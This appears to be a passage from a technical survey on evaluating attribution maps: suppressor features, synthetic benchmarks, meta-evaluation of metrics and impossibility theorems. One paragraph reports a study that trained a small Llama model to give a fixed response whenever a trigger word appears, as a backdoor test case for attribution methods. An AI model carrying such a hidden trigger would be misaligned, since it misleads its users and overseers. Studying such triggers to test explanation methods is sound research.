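A linear model's weights could also be treated as the right answer. Wilming and colleagues define one set of features that influence the model, which for a linear model are those with nonzero weights, and another set that are statistically related to the target. They argue that an explanation should highlight only features from the second set.

Whether LRP passes this test depends on which features count as important. In the four-point dataset for the two-feature model, LRP's z rule gives absolute scores of (3, 2), (1, 2), (1, 2) and (3, 2). If only x₁ is important, LRP ranks the features correctly for two of the four inputs, and its average AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. If every feature the model uses is important, both features should receive a score, so LRP makes no mistake.

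A third feature makes the difference between the methods clearer. Let x₃ = y + δ, where δ is noise unrelated to everything else. Since x₁ − x₂ gives y exactly, the best linear model gives x₃ a weight of 0. For the input (3, 2, 2), which produces an output of 1, the scores are as follows.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | yes | no | yes |
| Used by the model | yes | yes | no |
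| LRP, z rule | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| PatternNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The z rule highlights exactly the features that the model uses, while PatternNet highlights exactly those related to the target, including one that the model ignores. PatternAttribution multiplies the weight by the pattern, and the product is zero if either factor is zero, so it gives a score only to x₁, the only feature that both methods highlight. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of map by keeping only the features that both highlight, which PatternAttribution already does for a linear model. It never highlights a feature that the model ignores or that is unrelated to the target, but it leaves out x₂, which the model needed to make its prediction. A measure designed not to penalize omissions will not lower PatternAttribution's score for this.

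The best reason to require that highlighted features relate to the target is that people often use attribution maps to learn about the world. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a method that highlights suppressors would give false leads to researchers looking for the causes of a disease. It would also mislead someone looking for a way to change an outcome, since changing x₂ alters the prediction but not y. Wilming and colleagues add the familiar objection that x₂ never varies independently of x₁ in the training data, but they accept that a list of influential inputs can be useful for debugging.

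*cc-Shapley* (2026) objects to judging each feature separately, because features can carry information together that none of them carries alone. The suppressor is an example. Someone who knows only that x₂ is 2 learns nothing about y, but someone who also knows that x₁ is 3 can work out that y is 1. In causal diagrams, x₁ is called a collider because it has two causes, y and ε. These causes are otherwise unrelated, but once the value of x₁ is known, each gives information about the other.

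A classifier might use the copyright notice on the horse photographs because the notice appears mostly on pictures of horses. This shortcut would fail on other photographs. *Feature salience* describes another possibility, in which a watermark is unrelated to the class and the model uses it only to cancel unwanted variation. The model may then do just as well on images without a watermark. Both cases can produce the same map, so telling them apart requires checking whether the notice is correlated with the class in the data, or testing the classifier on photographs without it.

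Of the two answer keys, only the one based on what the model uses tests faithfulness. Wilming and colleagues' test therefore shows that LRP's maps are easy to misread, not that they misrepresent the classifier. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) reject putting faithfulness ahead of correctness as they define it. They doubt that tests of faithfulness can replace tests of correctness, because faithfulness measures can themselves favour suppressors.

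### Shapes that move

Clark and colleagues extended the suppressor test to tasks that a linear model cannot solve. Their images are 64 pixels square and show T and L shapes, each made of four blocks, on a noisy background. In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. The second task keeps these positions but multiplies the background by the shape instead of adding the shape to it. In the third, the position and rotation of the shapes vary between images. The fourth, called XOR, puts both shapes in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign.

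Clark and colleagues smoothed the background noise to create suppressors. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar values, so a pixel just outside the shape can be used to estimate the noise beneath the shape. They compared this background with unsmoothed noise and with ImageNet photographs. Each dataset had 40,000 images. They tested sixteen attribution methods on fully connected and convolutional networks and, for the linear task, on a linear model too.

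Clark and colleagues use two main measures. The first is the share of a map's total score that falls on the shape. The second, the earth mover's distance, is the effort needed to move the scores onto the shape, as if they were a pile of sand. In most cases, the smoothed background made the maps worse, as Clark and colleagues had expected. They declined to name a best method because results varied so much between tasks and networks. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different maps.

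PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but less well on most of the others, and they did worse when the shapes moved than when they stayed in place. On XOR, where both shapes occupy the same pixels in every image, they were the best of all the methods, though Clark and colleagues left out the XOR results for the convolutional network because that network had trouble training. This fits the earlier observation that pattern maps mostly reflect the whole training set, since an average over many images is a much better guide to a shape that stays in place than to one that can appear anywhere.

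XOR also shows a weakness in the definition of importance. Clark and colleagues say their answer key for this task agrees with the rule that a feature must be related to the target. But in both classes, the T is positive in half of the images and negative in the other half, and so is the L. No pixel is related to the class on its own, so under a strict reading of the rule the answer key would be empty. The shapes count as important only because Clark and colleagues also accept features that determine the class by construction. That is sensible, but it means accepting the point that *cc-Shapley* makes about interactions.

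A simple edge detector that never uses the network outperformed nearly all attribution methods on XOR and on the moving shapes when the background was smooth. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving shapes, which they had to make unusually conspicuous for the networks to learn the task. Still, a map of the image's edges cannot faithfully explain any network. A high score in this benchmark shows that a map highlights the informative pixels, which a method can do without using the model.

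### A local version of the pattern

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to keep the pattern's resistance to suppressors without its dependence on the whole dataset. Their method, PatternLocal, begins with a linear approximation of the model near one image, which can come from LIME. Let ỹ be the output of that approximation. PatternLocal then applies the covariance formula to the training data, giving more weight to images near the one it explains:

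a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the estimate stable when there are few nearby images.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, which a model can compute from (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). If s₁ is 1, s₂ is 2 and d is 1, the gradient of that product is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor x₃ gets a nonzero score. The linear approximation, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, simplifies to 2s₁ + s₂. Because d cancels, the approximation's covariance with x₃ is zero, and PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (2, 1, 0).

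This calculation assumes that the features vary together near the image in the same way as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighting makes them vary almost independently and by equal amounts. The formula then returns the gradient's direction, (2, 1, −1), which gives weight to the suppressor again. To remove suppressors, PatternLocal has to use a wide enough range of images, which makes the explanation less local.

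On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods for XOR and for moving shapes, although edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on a smooth background. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a convolutional network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The table shows the earth mover's distance and the share of the score that falls outside the lesions, first for the full maps and then for only the scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1. Lower values are better throughout.

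| Method | Distance, full map | Share outside, full map | Distance, top scores | Share outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On the full maps, PatternLocal did only slightly better than LIME and worse than the gradient methods and even the edge detector. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the top scores, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients put much less of its score outside the lesions, though this varied widely between scans. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole regions of the scan while the other methods scored pixels, which also affects the comparison. The claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms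 existing methods therefore does not hold for the scans.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings using the correct maps for a separate set of validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while the gradient and DeepLIFT had none. A doctor with a real scan has no correct map to tune against, so PatternLocal may do worse in practice. The comparison did not include LRP, PatternNet or PatternAttribution. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests a different remedy, removing the correlations between features from the data.

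### Drawn scenes, birds and grids of photographs

Other benchmarks use more natural pictures. In CLEVR-XAI (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022), a network answers questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as the colour of a particular object, and the map should highlight that object. FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) consists of computer-drawn birds with separate parts, so researchers can redraw a bird without its beak and see how the output changes, without leaving a grey square in the picture. CLEVR-XAI bases the right answer on what the question is about, while FunnyBirds bases it on what the network responds to. Clark and colleagues criticise most earlier benchmarks with known answers for leaving out realistic correlations between object and background, so they cannot show whether a method highlights suppressors.

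Grid tests use real photographs. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) build mosaics of four ImageNet pictures, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. They extend the Focus score of Arias-Duart and colleagues, which is the share of the total positive attribution that falls on the two pictures of the right class. If the positive attribution scores add up to 8 on those pictures and 2 on the others, the Focus score is 0.8. Fresz and colleagues also count negative attribution scores, which should fall on the other two pictures.

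Sixt and colleagues found that many modified backpropagation methods produce nearly the same map whichever class is being explained, and this kind of test could expose that fault. Suppose a mosaic shows four different classes and a method returns the same map for each of them. The shares of the map that fall on the four pictures add up to 1, so the average share on the correct picture is 0.25, the same as for a map that doesn't depend on the pictures.

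The test assumes that only pictures of a class contain evidence for it, as far as the network is concerned, but a "sports car" score could also respond to a road in another picture. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) prevent this by changing the network. As Fresz and colleagues describe it, each of the four pictures has its own classification head, which receives no information from the other three, so any attribution outside that head's picture must be an error.

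That makes the right answer certain, but it also makes the test easier for some methods. LRP, PatternAttribution and the gradient send scores back only along the network's connections, and no connections lead from a head to the other pictures. These methods should pass even if their heatmaps for the "cat" and "dog" logits would show the same cat. Grad-CAM could still fail, because it averages gradients over all positions and applies the averages to the whole grid.

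Rao and colleagues also compare all methods at the same layer. The gradient and LRP usually go all the way back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. If Grad-CAM keeps its scores inside the right picture more often, the reason may be the layer rather than the method. One can compare them fairly by stopping LRP at the last convolutional layer too, or by computing both methods at several layers. This would matter a great deal for PatternAttribution, because it loses information gradually on the way back to the pixels.

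### Networks built by hand

Another way to know what a model uses is to write its weights by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this in *XAI-Units* for a series of small networks, each performing one simple operation. They compare the approach to unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. They also trained an ordinary network on the same data for each task.

In the "conflicting features" task, one feature can cancel the effect of another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose normal temperature would be reassuring if they had not just taken fever medicine. Another task computes the logical "or" of its inputs. The table shows the mean squared error of the scores, so lower is better.

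| Method | Conflict, built by hand | Conflict, trained | "Or", built by hand | "Or", trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |

Every method Lee and colleagues tested did well on a plain weighted sum. They did not test LRP or the pattern methods, but LRP's z rule would match their correct scores better than PatternAttribution would. They obtained those scores by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, and measuring the change in the output, which for a linear model gives the z rule's scores.

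The benchmark also revealed a problem in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT. In one task, some features add the same amount to every logit, so they cannot affect the class probabilities and should score zero. DeepLIFT's error was 62.9 with Captum's default code. It fell to 0.991 when Lee and colleagues explained the logits, and to exactly 0 when they also applied a normalization step that the original DeepLIFT paper recommends for logits. Captum applied that step to the probabilities instead. Knowing the correct scores made it possible to trace the error to the code, which is much harder to do with a photograph.

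### From artificial to trained networks

The "or" task shows that such results may not carry over to other networks. The trained network computed almost the same function as the hand-built one, with an output error of only 0.002. Yet the error of gradient times input was about fifty times smaller on the trained network, where KernelSHAP was the worst method instead. An attribution method's error can therefore depend as much on the network's weights as on the function they compute.

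The conflict task supports the same conclusion. In the hand-built network, the cancellation pushes a neuron's input below zero, where the ReLU blocks the gradient, so the gradient methods give both features a score of zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained network spreads the cancellation over several neurons, which would leave some of the gradient intact. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not reflect real-world performance.

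The right answer is uncertain for a trained network. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the shapes. With integrated gradients, 95 percent of the scores fell on the shape for a convolutional network but only 68 percent for a vision transformer. The transformer may have relied more on the background, as Lee and colleagues suspect, or the method may work less well on transformers. Nobody knows which pixels the transformer used, so the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

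Lee and colleagues came closer to a known answer in a language model by training a small version of Llama 3.2 to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. In the version that responded to the trigger more reliably, removing one word at a time assigned all of the score to the trigger. Shapley value sampling assigned it 67 percent, LIME 37 percent and integrated gradients 4 percent. In the less reliable version, no method assigned it more than 8 percent, though the methods ranked in the same order. Removing words was almost certain to rank first, because the researchers had trained the model to respond to the presence of a single word.

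Synthetic tests are most convincing when a method fails a task that is simpler than its intended use. If LRP highlights suppressors in a linear model with 64 inputs, there is no reason to expect it to avoid them in VGG-16. Success is harder to generalise, as the pattern methods' results with moving shapes showed. It is also unclear how often suppressors affect explanations in practice. Wilming and colleagues say that this may differ considerably between fields, and recommend that users run simulations with realistic data from their own field before relying on a method. For the doctor with the scan, that would mean a test like the one with artificial lesions, using a network and images as close as possible to the real ones.

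## Whether the evaluation measures are themselves reliable

On some of the XAI-TRIS tasks, an edge detector that doesn't use the network outscored nearly all attribution methods. This casts doubt on the measure as well as the methods. Several research groups have therefore tested the evaluation measures themselves. Without known correct attributions, they can check whether a measure's results are consistent but not whether the measure is right.

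### Treating images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Psychometrics distinguishes a test's reliability, how consistent its results are, from its validity, whether it measures what its designers intend. In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is a test, each image is a rater who administers all the tests, and the evaluation measure's scores are the marks. If the measure is reliable, different images should produce roughly the same ranking of attribution methods.

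Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic for agreement among raters, puts a number on this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1, and random ones give about 0. Suppose methods A, B and C rank first, second and third on one image, and first, third and second on another. Their ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so D_o, the average squared difference, is about 0.67. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six ranks is 1.6, which is D_e, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/1.6, or about 0.58. With thousands of images, alpha nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images.

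Tomsett and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition, a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, and an edge detector. They used two measures, AOPC from the pixel-flipping test, in both removal orders, and what they call faithfulness, which is the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop in output when only that pixel is replaced. The table shows alpha calculated without the edge detector, with 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed for AOPC.

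| Measure | Filled with the average colour | Filled with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Values below 0.65 are often taken as a sign of unreliability. Even with the edge detector included, the highest value was 0.48.

The average AOPC over all 10,000 images was very precise, so an average can clearly separate two methods and still be a poor guide to which map is better for a single image, such as the one scan a doctor has. But a low alpha does not prove that the measure is at fault, since the best method may really differ from image to image.

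The measures also ranked the methods differently. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, but the edge detector and deep Taylor did best when the least relevant were replaced first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector does well in the second test because it gives low scores to flat areas, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. Their other explanation is that gradient times input and SHAP also give negative scores, so the second test starts by removing evidence against the class. On 59 percent of the images, the network was already more than 99 percent confident, so removing this evidence could hardly raise its output. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80 percent or less, these two methods did better than a random order.

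For individual maps, the correlation between faithfulness and AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. Changing only the fill colour gave correlations between 0.57 and 0.77. The two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP, which may indicate disagreement, because a large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and a small drop is good when the least relevant are. If the correlation was calculated from the raw drops, images on which SHAP did well in one order tended to be those on which it did badly in the other.

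These results all come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that measures can be unreliable, not that they always are. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) keeps their statistic but changes how the network is trained to make the rankings more consistent. The result then applies to the new network, as it does when a network is trained until its explanations agree.

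### Small and large disturbances

A measure can be consistent merely because it responds to nothing. The software MetaQuantus, from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, therefore checks that a measure barely reacts to minor disturbances and reacts clearly to disruptive ones. A minor disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, such as noise between −0.001 and 0.001 added to the pixels. A disruptive one changes the class, such as noise between 0 and 1. In separate runs, MetaQuantus disturbs the network's weights instead. It recomputes the maps and their scores each time and checks four things:

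1. After a minor disturbance, are the scores distributed as before? The result is the p-value of a statistical test, which is high when the two sets of scores are similar.
2. After a minor disturbance, does each attribution method keep its rank?
3. After a disruptive disturbance, are the scores distributed differently? The result is 1 minus the p-value.
4. After a disruptive disturbance, are the scores worse?

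The overall score is the average of the four results, each between 0 and 1. The table gives some of the ImageNet results, averaged over disturbances to the image and to the weights.

| Measure | Ranks kept after a minor disturbance | Scores worse after a disruptive one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Parameter-randomization test | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Random-logit test | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
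| Complexity of the map | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing game (top pixel on the object) | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A measure that returned random numbers would score about 0.46 overall. The ImageNet experiment ranked three attribution methods, so such a measure would keep a method's rank a third of the time. Its scores would get worse half the time, and both statistical checks would average 0.5. Faithfulness correlation scored only slightly higher overall, which fits *HiLRP*'s finding that the measure's results looked like noise. A measure that gave every map the same number would score 0.5, because it would pass both checks for minor disturbances and fail the other two.

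No measure came close to 1, partly because of the scoring method. When a disturbance only adds random scatter to the scores, the p-value in the first check averages 0.5, even for a good measure. The pointing game's results change little under disruption because even a poor map can easily hit a large object.

The fourth check is also debatable for measures of faithfulness. It assumes that an explanation gets worse when the network or image is disrupted, but the gradient of a network with damaged weights is still the exact gradient of that network. A measure that gave this gradient the same score as before could be correct and would still do worse on the check.

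### Comparing a map with its reverse

Even a stable score can be hard to interpret, since *Unifying VXAI* points out that few measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation. The same score can also mean different things for two images. Suppose a map has an AOPC of 0.4 on each of two photographs. On the first, most other rankings of the regions would score about 0.2, so the map is good. On the second, the map is ordinary, because the classifier fails whichever regions are perturbed first and almost any ranking would score 0.4.

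*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) addresses this problem by subtracting the score of the reversed map:

quality gap = score of the map − score of the reversed map

Reversing a map swaps its highest attribution score with its lowest, its second highest with its second lowest, and so on. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). If the reversed maps in the example had AOPCs of 0.05 and 0.4, the gaps would be 0.35 and 0. The usual alternative is to compare a map with a random one, but a single random map may be unusually good or bad, and averaging several takes more computation.

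The method's developers tested the quality gap, which compares a map with its reverse, on a table with ten features, where they could score all 3,628,800 possible rankings. It put 85 percent of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original measure. Comparisons with random maps needed more than six maps to match that result. On ImageNet, the reversed map was clearly better than one random map when the features were squares 32 pixels wide, but only slightly better when they were single pixels. In a MetaQuantus test on small pictures of clothing, pixel flipping scored 0.801 with the reversed map and 0.579 with one random map, while two localization measures hardly changed. Faithfulness correlation gained almost nothing on ImageNet.

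For pixel flipping, this is much the same idea as the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues, and it has the same limitation. The 85 percent figure counts agreement with the original measure as success, so if that measure is biased towards blurry maps, the quality gap probably is too.

### Seventeen methods and twenty measures

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison, called LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They tested 17 attribution methods on photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, using 20 measures, of which eleven concern faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. They used nine datasets, with three networks for each, and obtained 378,000 scores, 50 for each of 7,560 combinations.

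For each attribution method, Klein and colleagues tested whether measures in the same group gave it ranks that varied less than random ranks would. On images, this was true in only about 27 percent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The measures may also have agreed in some of the remaining cases, because a test on as few as three ranks can easily miss real agreement. For KernelSHAP, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases, but mainly because most of them ranked it near the bottom. The amount of disagreement varied little across networks and datasets.

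Some measures rank the same method very differently. On images, occlusion ranked second in faithfulness correlation and sixteenth in pixel flipping. LRP ranked first in sufficiency, which checks whether inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction, but between eleventh and sixteenth on the other ten faithfulness measures. A paper that reported only sufficiency could have presented LRP as the most faithful of the 17 methods.

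LRP's low ranks elsewhere do not show that every version of it performs poorly. The ranks combine results from two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Klein and colleagues had to use a different rule for the transformer, and they advise against using LRP on it. They also chose the methods' settings by looking at the maps. PatternNet and PatternAttribution were not among the 17 methods. *HiLRP*'s broad 2026 comparison covers more image-classification networks but only 14 methods.

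### How averages and settings pick the winner

If we settle such conflicts by averaging, the result depends on which measures we include. Suppose two kinds of measure score three attribution methods from 0 to 1. Method A gets 1 and 0, method B gets 0.7 and 0.7, and method C gets 0 and 1.

| Measures in the average | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each kind | 0.5 | **0.7** | 0.5 |
| Four of the first kind, one of the second | **0.8** | 0.7 | 0.2 |
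| One of the first kind, four of the second | 0.2 | 0.7 | **0.8** |

Any of the three methods can rank first, depending on which measures are included, because that choice acts as an unstated weighting. Measures without an upper limit add another problem, since one extreme score can outweigh all the others. Klein and colleagues avoid this by taking medians, converting them to ranks and reporting how widely each method's ranks vary. Their mean ranks still depend on which measures they include. At least six of their eleven faithfulness measures remove or restore features step by step, so that kind of test counts several times.

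Researchers can also choose the settings of a single measure. Suppose four attribution methods are equally good and each of ten settings puts one of them first at random. The chance that a particular method comes first at least once is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94 percent. Real settings are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but a researcher who tries several and reports the most favourable one can find support for a method that is no better than its rivals. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this choice of settings as an adversarial attack on the evaluation and reports large changes in outcomes across several datasets and models. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that rankings from deletion and insertion tests depend heavily on what replaces the missing pixels.

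Selective reporting doesn't require bad faith, because researchers often copy their settings from similar studies, and those settings may happen to suit one method. Choosing the measures and settings before seeing results would prevent this. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where the measures disagree. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, since Shanklin and colleagues treat the measures as different ways of defining faithfulness precisely.

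### Consistent measures that can still be wrong

A measure has to be reliable to be valid, but, as Fresz and colleagues note, reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, LATEC's three complexity measures hardly ever disagreed, and on images all of them ranked LRP's maps as the simplest and Grad-CAM's smooth, compact maps as much more complex. Klein and colleagues think this is backwards. The formulas treat every pixel separately, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one solid patch. Adding more measures of the same kind would have increased the agreement without correcting the error.

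Agreement between a measure and a method can be equally misleading. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some tests work so much like the methods they evaluate that high scores mainly reflect this similarity. LIME, for example, works much like a removal test, so it would have the same advantage every time such a test was repeated.

Establishing that a measure is valid would require attribution maps known to be correct. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create some by generating images from simple rules, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. MetaQuantus avoids the problem by testing only reliability, and its developers say validity remains an open question.

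It is easier to show that a measure is invalid, because some maps are known to be wrong. An edge detector's map is one of them, yet it scored highest when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, so a high score in that test was not evidence of faithfulness. The same check would be easy to add to the VGG-16 experiment in which PatternAttribution did well. Kindermans and colleagues compared PatternAttribution with a random order, but an edge detector would be a harder baseline because it also picks out the outlines of objects.

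## What theory says about choosing a single faithful method

Experiments can show that an evaluation measure is unreliable, but they leave open whether a better method or measure would settle which map is faithful. Some mathematical results limit what anyone can infer from attribution scores and suggest that some disagreement about faithfulness would remain even with perfect measurements.

### Opposite models with the same score

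Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a feature's score reveals about how the output responds when that feature changes a little. A loan applicant might want to know, for example, whether a higher income would improve their chances. The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ add up to the output for the input x minus the average output over a set of reference inputs X:

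Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Suppose a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature. A method is linear, in this sense, if it gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

The theorems also make two assumptions. The first is that some reference inputs lie outside the small range of feature values the user is asking about, as a black image does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. The second is that the set of possible models includes any behaviour the user wants to test within that range, combined with linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this assumption because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

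Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score for the feature, some model in the set has both. For example, if a model has only one feature, with an input of 1 and a reference of 0, completeness fixes that feature's score at f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5x up to 0.8, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
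| 1 − 0.25x up to 0.8, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The first two models have the same score, but raising the feature increases one model's output and decreases the other's. The third has a score of 0, even though its output responds to the feature as strongly as the first model's does.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of a test. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all models with the second. Then

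specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. This applies to whether raising a feature would help an applicant and to whether the output depends on a watermark at all.

This doesn't make the scores wrong. In the first two models, the score of 1 is correct because the output rises by 1 between the reference and the input. The mistake is to treat it as a measure of how the output responds to small changes in the input.

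Because trained networks may not be worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they calculated that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. (Their proof sets the average reference value to zero, a condition missing from the statement.) They then trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections, changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The image test was severe because each feature was a single pixel.

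They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a classifier responds to a watermark, one can change the watermark many times and record the output. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works for checking a specific suspicion, such as the copyright notice on the horse photographs, but not for a whole image.

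### Whether LRP and PatternAttribution are covered

Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss either method, but one can check both against the definitions of completeness and linearity. For a linear model with contributions of 6, 3 and −6 and a reference of zero, a complete and linear method must return exactly those numbers. LRP's alpha-beta rule returns 4, 2 and −3, and its z-plus rule returns 2, 1 and 0, so neither is linear in the required sense. The epsilon rule loses relevance, so it isn't complete.

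The z rule returns 6, 3 and −6, but it is not complete on networks with biases. In the saturation example, where the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, it gives the only feature a score of 0 instead of 1. Without biases, the z rule is complete for a reference of zero, but the set of models is then too small. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so with a single feature the output's slope can change only at zero, and the network cannot reproduce the second or third model in the table.

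PatternAttribution violates the linearity condition. In the two-feature model with weights (1, −1), the input (3, 2) gets scores of (1, 0). If the second feature drops to 1, the output becomes 2 and the scores become (2, 0). The first feature's score doubles even though its value and weight stay the same.

The theorems therefore don't apply to either method, but this doesn't guarantee that the methods' scores are reliable. Even in this linear model, PatternAttribution gives the second feature a score of 0, which is misleading about how small changes in that feature affect the output. Dividing the z rule's score of −2 by the feature's value of 2, by contrast, recovers the weight of −1.

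### Stronger claims than the theorem supports

The theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey wrongly summarize it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the proof doesn't show that methods must disagree, because it uses models on which all complete and linear methods return the same score.

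Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, where they write that attributions often fail to test properties of the model, though they leave out the restriction to complete and linear methods. Their own theorems extend to the gradient. The researchers start with all the functions a model could be, keep those that match its prediction for one input, and then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

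For linear functions, the gradient is informative because the prediction and the gradient together determine the function. It is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because one can alter such a function in a tiny area around the input to give it any gradient there without changing its values at other data points. The gradient becomes informative if the function's slope and curvature are limited. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

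Bilodeau and colleagues had proved that the gradient can be used to answer questions about small enough changes. The two results are compatible, because how small is small enough depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of complex models provide no tangible information unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or for the explanation's stability nearby. That conclusion is too strong for a trained network if its users have good reason to think it is smoother than an arbitrary function. But their framework does expose a gap in the idea of faithfulness, since an "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful and useless.

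### A best method for each neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the network f on altered versions of one input. Each method is then defined by its set of alterations, which they call a neighbourhood, and its loss, which measures how far g is from f. They show that eight methods fit this description with a linear g. The table leaves out one of these, a variant of LIME that adds random noise.

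| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | vanishingly small random changes | slope |
| SmoothGrad | larger random changes | slope |
| Gradient times input | the input scaled by a factor close to 1 | slope |
| Integrated gradients | the input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | slope |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | features switched off in groups, with different weights | output |
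| Occlusion | features switched one at a time | output |

Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit, but LRP's z rule does on ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input. The analysis does not cover PatternAttribution, which would be hard to include because its scores depend on training data as well as on the network's outputs.

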